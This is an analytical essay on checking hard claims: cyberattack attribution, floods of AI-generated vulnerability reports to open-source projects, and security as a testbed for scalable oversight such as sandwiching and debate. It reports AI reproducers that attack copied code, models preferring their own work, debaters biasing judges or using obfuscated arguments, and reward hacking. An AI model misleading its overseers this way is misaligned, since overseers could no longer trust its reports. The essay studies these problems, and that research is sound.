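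Investigators who obtain an attacker's server may find login records, payments and tools. Duqu's operators, for example, deleted files but left recoverable copies. Such traces show what happened on a machine, but investigators still have to connect it to a person and an employer. Leaked internal documents could show who gave the order, if they are genuine. Rid and Buchanan think the 2013 leaks from American and British intelligence made many outsiders more willing to believe these agencies' attributions. However, the leaks are better evidence of what the agencies can find out than of whether a particular accusation is right.

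Attributions are therefore most likely to be confirmed when the attackers are careless and within reach of the police. Even if nearly all of those attributions proved correct, we could infer little from them about the accuracy of accusations against a foreign spy agency whose officers will never stand trial.

### When several companies agree

Without a confession or a trial, people often look for agreement. Its value depends on whether the companies reached their conclusions independently.

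Suppose there are two equally likely suspects, and each of three companies names the right one 80% of the time. If all three name the same suspect using separate evidence, the odds that they are right are 4 × 4 × 4, or 64 to 1, which is about 98%. If they all relied on one shared database, the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%, because the second and third reports add no new evidence.

Every company that trusted the copied header in Olympic Destroyer would have blamed Lazarus, so ten of them agreeing would have been no stronger evidence than one company's conclusion. But the companies disagreed. Kaspersky's analysts mention that colleagues elsewhere had noticed similarities with Chinese groups as well as with Lazarus, and that disagreement was a reason for caution.

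Companies' labels for attackers make it harder to tell when they agree on who carried out an attack. Each company groups attacks by its own methods, so one may see a single campaign where another sees two. In their *Alert*, Japan's National Police Agency and the American agencies FBI and DC3 blame a theft from the company DMM Bitcoin on TraderTraitor, which they consider part of the Lazarus Group. If one company blames TraderTraitor for an attack and another blames Lazarus, they may mean the same people or different teams covered by the Lazarus label.

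Agreement between companies is stronger evidence when each contributes something new, such as records from a different victim. Publishing their findings helps companies do this. After Stuxnet was discovered, several companies and research institutes published detailed analyses of different parts of it, and each could correct the others.

### Language models and the answer key

A language model can write a plausible attribution in seconds, but the reader still has to check every claim in it. Pedraza Pohlenz, Hadi and colleagues (2026) warn in *LCC-LLM* that models analysing malware invent technical clues, misidentify attack methods and assign files to malware families without evidence. A responder who trusts an invented server address may spend hours searching for traffic that never existed, or blame the wrong attacker.

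The researchers built a system meant to tie a model's claims to evidence. It includes a collection of about 34,000 Windows programs, with reconstructed source code and maps of how their functions call one another. Ordinary analysis tools supply facts about a file, the system looks up related threat reports, and a separate step checks the clues in the model's answer before the answer reaches an analyst. The researchers also trained two open models on examples from the collection.

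Across 43 types of malware-analysis task, the average semantic similarity was 0.634. This measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of a reference text, not the share of answers that were right. "Lazarus wrote this program" and "Sofacy wrote this program" are very similar sentences, but at most one can be true. In a separate trial on real malware, the system scored 10 out of 10 for producing structured analyses with the expected evidence, guidance and reports. These are useful to an analyst, but a complete report can still name the wrong attacker. Ten successes are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely, since they are compatible with a true rate of about 70%.

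"Attribution" in this work mostly means naming the malware family, which is an early step in the chain. Several groups can use the same family, and knowing the family doesn't identify a sponsor.

A more basic problem is that the reference labels consist largely of earlier judgments by security companies and other analysts. Pedraza Pohlenz and colleagues look up each file in threat-intelligence sources and match it to other files by a fingerprint of the system functions it uses. They then standardise the family names, and label the file "Unknown" if they find no match. This is a practical way to label 34,000 files, but if an earlier judgment was wrong, a model can match the label and still be wrong.

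The same would be true of a test that asked models to name the group behind an attack, and the errors would be harder to find. Antivirus labels often change within weeks as companies re-examine a file, but an attribution to a foreign state may stand for decades without anyone being able to test it. If a test had taken its answer key from analysts deceived by the forged Olympic Destroyer header, it would have marked "Lazarus" as correct and taken a point from any model that noticed the forgery.

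Errors in the answer key make a model's score less reliable, as wrong antivirus labels do. If a company's attributions are right 90% of the time and a model agrees with 90% of them, the model's true accuracy could be from 80% to 100%. Testing the model on attacks that happened after its training would stop it from repeating reports it had memorised, but someone would still have to attribute those attacks to create the answer key.

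### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026, thieves took more than $6 billion from Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. TRM Labs, an American company that traces cryptocurrency, attributed the theft to North Korea in *North Korea Steals USD 6.36 Billion From Binance in the Largest Hack* (2026), dated the same day. Reuters' *Blockchain analysis firm TRM says N. Korea behind $6.3 bil. Binance crypto* (2026) reports that the company blamed TraderTraitor "with high confidence". The FBI also named North Korea two days after the theft.

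Cryptocurrency makes part of an attacker's identity unusually easy to check, because blockchains publicly record which addresses sent and received each payment, though not who owns those addresses.

| Claim | Can an outside reader check it? |
|---|---|
| About $6.36 billion left Binance's wallets | Largely, from the blockchains and Binance's own statements |
| The money went to addresses on the FBI's list | Largely, by following the payments, though this takes skill and time |
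| TraderTraitor controlled those addresses | Only in part, for example if they connect to addresses from earlier thefts |
| TraderTraitor works for North Korea | Mostly by relying on earlier findings by governments and companies |
| North Korea's leaders ordered this theft | No |

Even following the payments was hard. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports an estimate by the tracing company Elliptic that the thieves had made about 40,000 transactions through 12,000 wallets, moving to a new wallet every 25 seconds. Outsiders also can't inspect the computers the intruders broke into. Binance first blamed an engineer's compromised laptop, then said it had found "additional points of breach". Its chief executive said the attackers had destroyed tools and traces as they went.

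The way the money moved is weaker evidence of who stole it than it may seem. Michael Barnhart, a researcher who has tracked North Korean hackers for years, told Greig that TraderTraitor quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese money launderers. After that, people who think they are watching North Korea move the money are watching the launderers. If the same launderers also worked for other thieves, investigators who recognized the laundering pattern could blame the wrong group.

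TRM Labs based its judgment on "robust on and off-chain intelligence". Readers can look for the on-chain part in the public records. The off-chain part could be anything from seized messages to an informant's tip, and readers can't weigh it without knowing what it is.

North Korea's record makes the accusation plausible. Chainalysis, another tracing company, attributes almost 90% of the money lost to cryptocurrency hacks in 2026 to the country. Someone who knew nothing else about a huge theft could reasonably start with North Korea as the main suspect. But that percentage is calculated from attributions, and if it counts the Binance theft as North Korea's, using it as evidence that North Korea carried out that theft is circular.

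North Korea denied involvement. *North Korea denies involvement in Binance hack and criticizes FBI probe* (Kim and Kim, 2026) quotes Kim Yo Jong, the North Korean leader's sister, who accused the United States of "blindly linking" her country with cybercrime. A government would probably deny involvement whether or not it was guilty, so the denial barely changes the odds that North Korea carried out the attack.

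Based on the public evidence, North Korea is by far the most likely culprit, but readers have to rely largely on the reputations of the FBI and the tracing companies. Some urgent decisions didn't require that trust. Radcliffe reports in *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* that the FBI asked cryptocurrency companies to block transactions linked to the listed addresses. To justify blocking them, a company needed to know only that the addresses held stolen money, not who had stolen it. Sanctions against North Korea would depend on the claims further down the table, which are much harder to check.

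### Should governments show their evidence?

Governments have good reasons for keeping evidence secret. If an agency publishes an intercepted message, the sender will change how he communicates, and an informant may be killed. Attackers learn even from technical reports that they have been discovered. Within an hour of Kaspersky publishing its report on Careto, the operators dismantled their system, which ended the spying but also any chance of learning more by watching it. Attackers can also study the mistakes described in reports and avoid repeating them.

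When the evidence is secret, the public has to judge an accusation by its source. In 2012, the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, described the attack on Saudi Aramco in a speech and mentioned Iran a few paragraphs later. The press widely understood him to be blaming Iran, but he had offered no evidence of a link, so there was nothing to check. An agency's track record would be a better basis for trust, but people seldom know how many of its past attributions of attacks by states were right.

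Rid and Buchanan accept the case for secrecy but think officials are often too cautious. In their view, publishing more makes an accusation more credible, lets other experts correct it, and helps potential victims defend themselves. An agency can help potential victims without exposing an informant, since a list of malicious servers is useful even to someone who doesn't know who runs them.

They also urge governments and companies to express their uncertainty in words such as "likely". This would be more useful if each claim had its own level of confidence. An agency could then say it is nearly certain that two thefts were connected, fairly confident about which group was responsible, and unsure who gave the order. If it states only "high confidence" in the whole accusation, readers can't tell which of these claims it means.

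## How far do AI checkers and stricter report rules lower the cost?

Maintainers can refuse to spend time on a vulnerability report that comes without evidence, whereas the public can't make an intelligence agency show its evidence. Many projects now ask reporters to do more of the checking themselves, and some companies use AI to filter claims before a person sees them.

### Asking the reporter for evidence

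The Cloud Native Computing Foundation, or CNCF, supports open-source projects such as Kubernetes, which runs programs across many servers. Its advice for people who find flaws with AI divides the work like this:

1. The reporter compares the finding with the project's threat model and drops it if the project has ruled out that kind of flaw.
2. She writes a reproducer and makes sure it works on the real program and shows a vulnerability, not just a bug.
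3. She drafts a fix and tests it.
4. She reviews everything herself before sending it and stays available for questions.
5. The maintainer runs the reproducer. Reports without one get low priority.
6. The maintainer decides how serious the flaw is, reviews or rewrites the fix, and releases it.

Other organisations have similar rules. CyberScoop reports that GitHub accepts AI-assisted submissions to its bug bounty if the sender has verified and reproduced the flaw and includes a working proof of concept. According to *AI Bug Reports Are Drowning Open Source*, the Linux kernel's developers want short plain-text reports with a verified reproducer. The Swiss telecoms company Swisscom followed curl in requiring reporters to disclose any use of AI, according to Socket's *oss maintainers demand ability to block copilot generated issues and prs*. Disclosure may make a maintainer more cautious, but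 it doesn't help her decide whether the claim is true.

AI makes reproducers easy to write, so requiring one deters careless reporters less than it used to. The rule still makes sense, because Liu and colleagues found that reporters who used AI to reproduce a bug were more likely to send a valid report.

Some reproducers prove nothing about the real program. CNCF's contributors have seen AI models copy code out of a project, or write similar code, and then attack that instead of the project itself. The attack works, so the maintainer has to read the reproducer to notice that it never tests the real program. CNCF considers the use of substitute code a hint that the real program isn't vulnerable.

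Asking for fixes can also create work. In October 2026, Stenberg's weekly email described a steep rise in AI-assisted code changes, some from people who didn't seem to understand what their AI agent had written. Curl now limits each contributor to two open proposed changes at a time, whether or not they use AI.

CNCF gives no figures on whether its advice has reduced the work. Even near-perfect reports can overwhelm a maintainer, as happened with radare2, a free reverse-engineering toolkit. Its main developer, pancake (2026), describes in *Myths in R2Land* how he enrolled in Anthropic's OSS Scanner and received 372 reports by email two weeks later. The reports included reproducers, crash logs and clear explanations, and he spotted no false positives.

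A maintainer of the image-processing program ImageMagick says that it usually takes 30 minutes to an hour to read and understand a security report, according to 商傳媒's *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. At that rate, 372 reports would take him 186 to 372 hours, or about five to nine working weeks, not counting time spent on fixes. He maintains more than a million lines of code as a hobby, and the project's guidelines call for publishing and fixing any known vulnerability within 24 hours.

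### Ending payments, pausing and publishing

Curl has tried several ways to reduce the number of reports or share the work. One was ending rewards, which Stenberg hoped would remove the incentive to send AI slop, according to Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports*. Slop has since become rare, but the total number of reports has grown. In September 2025, curl was getting three or four a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025). During one bad stretch in October 2026, it got about ten a day, roughly twenty times as many.

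Some people have suggested requiring a deposit from reporters, which would again discourage bad reports. LeadDev reports that Stenberg rejected the idea because he thinks open-source projects should be accessible to everyone. A careful reporter who found a real bug could also lose the deposit by misjudging whether curl would call it a vulnerability.

In summer 2026, curl stopped accepting vulnerability reports for a month. A pause lets tired volunteers rest, but it also delays work on serious flaws. That autumn, someone reported a flaw that the team rated high, a rating it had given only two others since 2021. The team brought the next release forward by a few weeks to fix it (Stenberg, 2026, *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*). If the report had arrived at the start of the pause, users might have waited an extra month for the fix.

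Publishing reports lets other people help assess them. *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (Stenberg, 2026) says that all of curl's key maintainers felt overloaded when the project moved its low- and medium-severity reports into the open. Outsiders can now comment on whether a reported flaw is real and how serious it is before the security team decides. They can also help write the advisory and work out when the flaw entered the code. But maintainers have to read these comments, and wrong ones give them more claims to check. The policy has been in force only since 26 October, so it's too early to know how much time it saves.

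Attackers can read public reports too. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) summarises Anil Madhavapeddy's argument that AI agents can turn public clues about a flaw into a working attack, so projects need to release fixes faster. Linux developers still treat AI-detected bugs as public by default, reasoning that several people with similar tools may find the same bug on the same day. Bressers (2026), in *Dear Open Source Developers*, urges other projects to adopt something like curl's version of this policy, which limits the danger by keeping high and critical flaws private.

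### The GitHub and Microsoft pilot

In November 2026, Wolf and Cochran (2026), in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*, presented a pilot in which GitHub and its owner Microsoft turned thousands of raw AI findings into 99 private reports for six open-source projects. 商傳媒 describes the steps:

1. Microsoft's MAI Cyber model scanned the code.
2. GitHub Security Lab removed duplicates.
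3. Seven Microsoft researchers checked by hand that the problems were real, and worked out fixes.
4. The researchers sent the maintainers private reports.
5. The maintainers reviewed the reports, repaired the code and released new versions.

The pilot shares its codename, MDASH, with a Microsoft scanning system that does some of its own filtering. ai-era.pages.dev's *MDASH* describes more than 100 specialised AI agents, including auditors, debaters, agents that remove duplicates, and provers that try to show a flaw is exploitable.

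If "thousands" means at least 2,000, fewer than 5% of the raw findings became reports. By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws, and 14 of those fixes had appeared in official releases. Maintainers therefore accepted at least 55 reports. The other 44 may have been pending, and 商傳媒 doesn't say how many maintainers rejected.

The human checks took about two days per project. If one researcher handled each project, the total was 12 working days, or about an hour per report. If all seven worked on every project, the total was 84 working days, or nearly seven hours per report. The researchers spent some of this time rejecting findings that never became reports.

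The pilot helped the maintainers. ImageMagick's maintainer said that checked reports with suggested fixes made the work much more efficient. But Microsoft's researchers did much of the work volunteers would otherwise have done, and somebody would have to pay for the same service at thousands of other projects. Microsoft also announced a new security model at the same time, so it had a commercial reason to present the results well. A maintainer of Netty, a networking library in the pilot, said that the hard part is now fixing flaws, which depends on maintainers' limited time.

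Anthropic's much larger programme shows how difficult it is to expand human review. Help Net Security published figures in September showing that outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of the programme's 23,019 findings (8%). By early November they had reviewed 6,376 of nearly 38,000 (17%). VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reports that only 217 findings were marked as fixed. Anthropic had added almost 12,000 findings since September, but only 15 fixes. Some fixes may be missing from the public record, but a great many would have to be missing to close the gap between findings and fixes.

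#### Real flaws that a filter discards

The pilot's filter also needs a test of recall, because 商傳媒 doesn't estimate how many real flaws the filter discarded. Suppose there were 3,000 raw findings and all 99 reports were correct. If 2% of the other 2,901 findings were real flaws that nobody else had reported, the filter discarded 58 of 157 real flaws, or 37%. The maintainers wouldn't know about those 58 because they saw only the 99 reports.

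Removing duplicates can also discard real flaws, as it did in DARPA's contest. A team could estimate such losses by having experts check a random sample of discarded findings, or by planting known flaws before the scan. Both take time that the filter was supposed to save, but a few hundred checks would be enough to detect a serious problem.

### Why a second AI opinion is weaker than a test

CNCF suggests that maintainers triage reports by giving an AI model the threat model and the report, asking which part of the threat model the flaw would violate, and then trying to reproduce the flaws that pass this check. The model's answer is unproven and may be wrong for the same reason as the report. If the model that wrote the report and the model checking it both treat a web address fixed in the code as one an attacker can change, as in the Browser-use report, the false claim will pass.

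Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 claims, of which 200 are true and 800 are false. A checker approves all the true claims and 10% of the false ones. Now suppose 240 of the false claims rest on a misunderstanding that the checker shares, so it approves all 240 and 10% of the other 560.

| Checkers that must approve a claim | False claims approved | Share of approved claims that are true |
|---|---|---|
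| One, with no shared errors | 80 | 71% |
| Two, with no shared errors | 8 | 96% |
| One, with shared errors | 296 | 40% |
| Two, with the same shared errors | 246 | 45% |

A second checker helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's, but hardly at all if it misses the same things. In that case, oversight can look stable while it gets worse, as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* warns. In the example, a team that counted only approvals by both checkers could not see the 240 shared mistakes.

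Models may also favour their own work. The research group Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that AI models preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch AI used tasks from its own research, so the result doesn't show how strong the bias would be in security. It is still a good reason not to let a model make the final decision on its own findings.

Using models from different companies may help, but the models can still make the same errors. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI AppSec tools agree on just 5% of security findings* that AI security tools rarely found the same things. Low agreement doesn't show that the tools' mistakes are independent, because a tool may miss a flaw without having judged it harmless. A company that acted only on findings the tools agreed on would discard the other 95%, including any real flaws that only one tool had found.

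A reproducer or a proof checker is a more independent test because the result doesn't depend on whether another model finds the claim convincing. AI can build and run the test, which saves people a lot of work. Someone still has to check that it tests the real program, since a reproducer that attacks copied code repeats the original mistake.

### Findings that companies never check

Companies often run out of time to check what their tools report. *Nearly half of big firms shelve or close vulnerability findings* (Zorz, 2026) describes a survey of 214 experts by ProjectDiscovery, which sells vulnerability-scanning tools. At organisations with at least 5,000 employees, nearly half of the security teams close findings or lower their priority without fully verifying them. Most large companies had more than 1,000 findings awaiting triage, and about a quarter had more than 10,000. At half an hour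 each, 10,000 findings would take one person nearly three years to check.

Among the teams that skip full verification, 57% said that at least three-quarters of the findings they do check are real. Zorz concludes there isn't much reason to think the unchecked ones are noise. But teams probably check the most convincing findings first, so a smaller share of the rest is likely to be real. Even if only a quarter were, a company that shelved 1,000 unchecked findings would leave 250 real flaws open.

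Just over a third of the respondents said AI was helping them triage faster, while nearly half said it was giving them more findings. The teams with faster triage were less unhappy about their backlogs, but Zorz points out that teams already doing well may have adopted AI first.

### Do outside reports still deserve special treatment?

In *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore*, Valsorda (2026) argues that maintainers no longer owe outside reporters a prompt investigation. When he led the security team for the Go programming language, he taught new members the opposite. At the time, reporters offered rare insight and kept it secret until a fix was ready. Now maintainers and attackers can get similar findings from AI, so the bottleneck is deciding which ones are real. He thinks strangers can't help much with that, and that reading their reports is about as productive as reading a model's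 output. He had recently argued that curl's month-long pause went too far, but he could no longer defend that position when he wrote the post.

In *Needle problem?*, Ellis (2026) agrees that triage is the bottleneck but thinks it is a mistake to turn reporters away. He says limits on AI-assisted reports or less experienced reporters can help for a while, but a real vulnerability is a risk whoever finds it. Ellis helped build the bug bounty platform Bugcrowd, whose triage system put avoiding the dismissal of real flaws ahead of almost everything else. He argues that wrongly dismissing a real report is worse than spending an hour on a false one, because the flaw stays open and the person who found it may stop reporting. Triage is also skilled work, so hiring more people won't fix the problem by itself. Half of the respondents in ProjectDiscovery's survey also said that more staff wouldn't solve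 their problem.

Ellis cites a talk about Microsoft's own queue, where submissions had risen tenfold to around 10,000 a month and the share with nothing to fix had fallen from a peak of 42% to 24%. An engineer needs at least an hour to establish that a reported problem doesn't exist, so the reports with nothing to fix take at least 2,400 hours a month, enough to occupy about 15 full-time engineers. At the old volume of about 1,000 reports a month, even the peak rate would have meant only about 420 hours.

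Valsorda's argument depends on whether different people's AI tools find the same flaws. Curl's many duplicates suggest that they often do. But radare2's developer fixed everything that an OpenAI tool found earlier in 2026, and Anthropic's scanner then found 372 more problems. Another search can therefore be useful, but this case doesn't show that a stranger has to do it, because the developer asked for the scan himself. Maintainers without the means or time to run several good tools still have more to gain from outsiders.

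AI could plausibly take over the part of triage that checks whether a flaw exists, given how accurate the radare2 reports were, but it seems less likely to take over the decisions that follow. *curl on OSS-Scanner* reports that curl received reproducers with its 45 findings from the same scanner, and its maintainers still had to work out that only five were vulnerabilities. A better reading of the project's threat model might have spared them some of that work, but they would still have had to review the fixes.

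## Is security a good test case for supervising stronger AI?

Curl's maintainers can understand the AI reports they receive, but they get too many of them. Researchers who study scalable oversight also want to know whether people could supervise an AI system that was better than they are at the judgments themselves. To test a method, they need tasks where the AI is stronger than its supervisor but somebody can still find out who was right. Security seems to offer such tasks, for five reasons:

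1. Security judgments range from very cheap to very expensive to check.
2. Later events settle some of the expensive ones, so researchers can score the verdicts people gave earlier.
3. There are qualified experts who can grade the results.
4. AI already works at or above expert level on some security tasks.
5. Mistakes have real consequences.

### How well the premises hold

The strongest of these premises is that security claims vary widely in how hard they are to check. A maintainer can confirm a crash in seconds, but outsiders may never learn who ordered an attack. Researchers could therefore try the same supervision method on easy and hard claims within one field.

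Later events settle some hard questions, such as when attackers exploit a flaw that auditors missed, an antivirus company revises a label, or the police arrest a suspect who confesses. But this happens only in some cases, which causes serious problems for measurement.

Security experts disagree with each other, and even with their own earlier judgments, about severity scores and patches. Their grades are useful but can be wrong.

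There is good evidence that AI can perform at expert level on small tasks. In *Humans vs. Machines*, Doria, De Rosa and colleagues (2026) gave nine models two small compiled programs that human reverse engineers had already analysed. Each model tried each program five times and could earn up to seven points for explaining how the program worked. GPT-5.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K3 matched the best human group on both programs, meaning that the researchers could rule out a shortfall of more than one point, a fairly generous margin on a seven-point scale. Real programs are also larger. In a collection of 4,000 programs, between 1.9% and 39.1%, depending on the type of program, were too long for a model to hold in memory at once, even with room for a million tokens (word fragments).

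The successful models also worked differently from people. Human analysts kept returning to the same functions, while the models jumped around the program, gathered a lot of code and rarely looked at anything twice. A supervisor who expects an AI system to work the way she does may find its log hard to follow.

The premises about experts and strong AI can conflict. If an AI system is better than every expert, an expert who disagrees with it may be wrong, as Microsoft says happened several times with Project Ire. Experts then can't reliably grade the supervisors, and researchers need a test program or later events to learn the answer.

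The high stakes in security are hard to dispute after the Binance theft. They make paying experts easier to justify, but they also make organisations reluctant to share their cases.

### Is checking really easier?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), AI researcher Jason Wei argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify. He considers a task easy to verify if people agree on what a good answer is, a check takes seconds, many checks can run at once, and the result closely tracks the quality of the answer. Ideally, the check also ranks answers instead of just passing or failing them.

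Running a reproducer and checking a formal proof both meet all of these conditions except the last. The fast progress on both fits Wei's prediction. Epp concludes in *Winning the AI Cyber Race* that AI helps attackers more than defenders. An attacker learns at once whether a break-in worked, while a defender may never learn whether an alert was real.

Epp thinks defenders can catch up by building better automatic checks. He contrasts Project Ire's 98% precision on Windows drivers with about 12% for a Google system that reconstructs break-ins from logs, and attributes the difference to Ire's checking tools. The comparison is weak because the tasks were different and Ire missed most of the malware in its harder test.

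John Wentworth, who writes about AI alignment, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022) that checking a solution is not generally easier than producing one. He says people get the opposite impression from problems whose solutions happen to be easy to check. His counterexample is writing a program that eventually stops. Such a program is easy to write, but no method can determine for every possible program whether it stops.

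In the comments under his post, one person wrote that checking whether a program is secure is harder than writing a secure one. Another replied that it is extremely hard to tell whether code has a flaw, but quite easy to verify a correct claim that it has one, and AI can supply such claims. If a sceptic can't follow the reasoning, the person making the claim can carry out the attack on a test system. Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, similarly says in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that a person can judge a bug a model points out much more easily than she can find it herself.

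A third commenter pointed out that this leaves a problem unsolved, because people can fix every flaw an AI system reports and still have no reason to believe its claim that none are left.

Wei and Wentworth disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei himself gives examples of claims that take longer to check than to make, such as the statements in an essay or the benefits of a new diet. In security, reported crashes and machine-checked proofs support Wei, while "this code has no flaws" and "this file is benign" support Wentworth. Attribution fits neither argument well. It is hard because the evidence is secret or missing, so more computing wouldn't help much.

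People can also make checking easier by preparing for it. Wei's example is writing good tests before anyone submits a program. A commenter on Wentworth's post mentions websites that accept a simpler format instead of HTML from users, because it's hard to verify that a piece of HTML is harmless. Curl's written security policy similarly makes vulnerability reports easier to check, though some cases remain hard.

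If Wei is right, AI will improve fastest on tasks that people can already check with a program, where they least need a new method of oversight. On other tasks, developers have to train AI on human opinions, and a model can learn to win approval without being right. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth says he cares about the dispute because people could safely delegate a great deal of work to AI if verification were generally easy.

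### Sandwiching

Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, developed an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra had proposed a year earlier. It is called sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between that of two groups of people:

1. Researchers choose a task on which a model knows more than typical people but less than experts.
2. Non-experts try to get reliable answers from the model, without any help from experts.
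3. The experts then grade the result.
4. The researchers improve the method and repeat the experiment, until non-experts can succeed at the first attempt.

Non-experts checking an AI's security claims are in the position everyone would be in with an AI that outperformed all humans. Security experts can check the non-experts' judgments, which lets researchers find mistakes that nobody could detect with such an AI.

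Bowman and colleagues tried a simple version in which people chatted with an unreliable model before answering multiple-choice questions. One set of questions came from specialised exams, and the other was about stories that take 15 to 30 minutes to read, though participants had only five minutes. People with the model scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone, and up to 36 points higher than people alone.

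The experiment was small, with 100 questions per task and results from four people on each. The researchers left out a fifth person in each group because that person did so well without help (84% on the exam questions, compared with 57% for the others). They also used an existing answer key instead of experts. This works when every question has one agreed answer, but questions about severity or intent often don't.

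Security seems to meet the condition that non-experts do badly on their own. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026) describes programmers who wrote code for two security tasks, some with AI help. None of the programs was fully secure, but most participants were confident that theirs was. However, they were judging their own work and might have been more critical of a stranger's.

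### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having two AI systems argue for different answers before a human judge. Each tries to win, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes. The method depends on their central claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They say whether this is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

One of their examples shows how a debate can save the judge work. Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, disagree about how many prime numbers there are below 1,000. The correct answer is 168, but Alice says 169 because she counts 851 as prime. Bob makes her count the primes below and above 500 separately, and points to the half that contains the mistake. She then has to split that half in the same way. After about ten rounds, they disagree only about 851, and the judge only has to check that it equals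 23 × 37.

In a debate, an opponent can refute some security claims, such as "this code has no flaws", by naming one input that causes a crash, which the judge can then run. If the opponent finds no flaw, the judge knows no more than a maintainer whose scanner found nothing.

Irving and colleagues tested debate on a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% when two debaters chose the pixels. The experiment showed little about how people judge arguments, because the judge was a program and the debaters couldn't lie about a pixel.

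#### What can go wrong in theory

A debate can fail even when one debater is honest. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes "obfuscated arguments", in which a claim rests on many smaller claims and one of them is false, but neither debater knows which. A long argument that no path through a program leads to a particular fault could easily have this problem. The opponent may suspect that the argument is wrong but be unable to show the judge where.

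Both debaters may also be dishonest. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) point out in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* that debate assumes one of the two systems argues for the truth. Their method needs only one system, which may lie. The checker asks the system a question, restores it to an earlier saved state and asks something else, so the system can't adapt each answer to the other questions. The system has to commit to all the human judgments its conclusion depends on, and the checker tests a small random sample of them.

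Sampling works only if the conclusion would still hold with a small share of the judgments wrong, and many security conclusions wouldn't. If one of a program's 10,000 functions is unsafe, the claim "every function is safe" is false, but someone who samples 100 functions has only a 1% chance of picking the unsafe one. Sampling would work much better for a claim such as "at least half of these alerts are false", provided the true share wasn't too close to half.

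Even a correct verdict may not be enough, because in Holland and colleagues' theoretical model, a debater can win honestly and still choose arguments that influence what the judge believes about something else. For example, in a debate about whether a flaw is serious, one system might always illustrate its points with one company's past mistakes. Every statement could be true and the verdict right, but the judge would come away distrusting that company. In the model, such small effects can add up over many rounds without changing who wins. Holland and colleagues propose a check for persistent bias, which limits the one strategy they studied but makes more work for the judge, and they haven't tested it with people.

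### What happens with human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) collected 507 human judgments about little-known scientific and technological developments. Non-expert participants chose between a true and a false statement, read an exchange and chose again. The debates were between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5. For comparison, some participants questioned a single AI adviser that argued for one of the statements.

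| What participants did | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Read a debate, then answered a related question | 50.6% | 58.4% |
| Questioned a single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Read a debate, then voted as a group, with weighted votes | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The gains for the first and last groups were statistically significant, so debate helped people correct mistaken beliefs, while a single adviser didn't. But the percentages in the first row fit a group of 92 judges. For a group that size, the 95% interval around 57.6% runs from 47% to 67%. These judges' accuracy after the debate may therefore have been no better than the 50% expected from guessing, which is too low to rely on when closing vulnerability reports.

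Style can influence the verdict too. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, had 369 people read debates about detective stories with known culprits. In most debates, one side used a rhetorical trick: jargon, extra length, faulty logic or repeated appeals to an early impression. The tricks moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them, whether or not that side was right. No single trick had a clear effect.

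The researchers kept only debates in which the trick swayed at least one AI judge, so the average debate is probably less vulnerable to it. Still, security reports are full of jargon, and curl's maintainers already complain about how long the reports are.

People seem to check AI answers better when AI points them to the relevant evidence than when it explains the answer. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers against a document. A tool that found relevant passages made them faster than reading the whole document, with about the same accuracy. AI explanations also made them faster, but participants trusted the explanations too much and made more mistakes. This wasn't a security study, but it supports asking for a line of code or a reproducer before asking for an argument.

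### AI judges

Many debate experiments replace the human judge with a weaker model. This costs less, but it tests whether debate helps a weaker model rather than a person. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Goodman and Shah, 2024) found that debate helped when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge, but results were mixed when both sides had the same information. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy as a judge from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, though the fall could be due to chance.

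*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers a plausible explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, one model proposes an answer to a programming or logic problem, another says whether it agrees, and a weaker model decides whether the answer is right. The researchers already had tests or an answer key, so they could score every verdict.

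Adding the critic helped in three of the five model pairs tested. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge mostly summarised the critic's opinion without checking it. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the difference is similar to that between a maintainer running a reproducer and trusting the report without running it.

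Rebuttals made no measurable difference, so a single critique gave most of the benefit with less effort. This is encouraging for security, where maintainers barely have time to read one report, let alone an exchange about it.

Researchers have also used debate to train models. Carro and colleagues describe their 2026 paper, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, as the first evidence that this training makes models less likely to earn high scores without properly doing the task. The instructions barred the paper's AI judges from running code or searching for information, so a security judge who can run a program has a large advantage over them.

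### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have had human judges use debate or sandwiching to decide whether security claims are true. Several studies come close:

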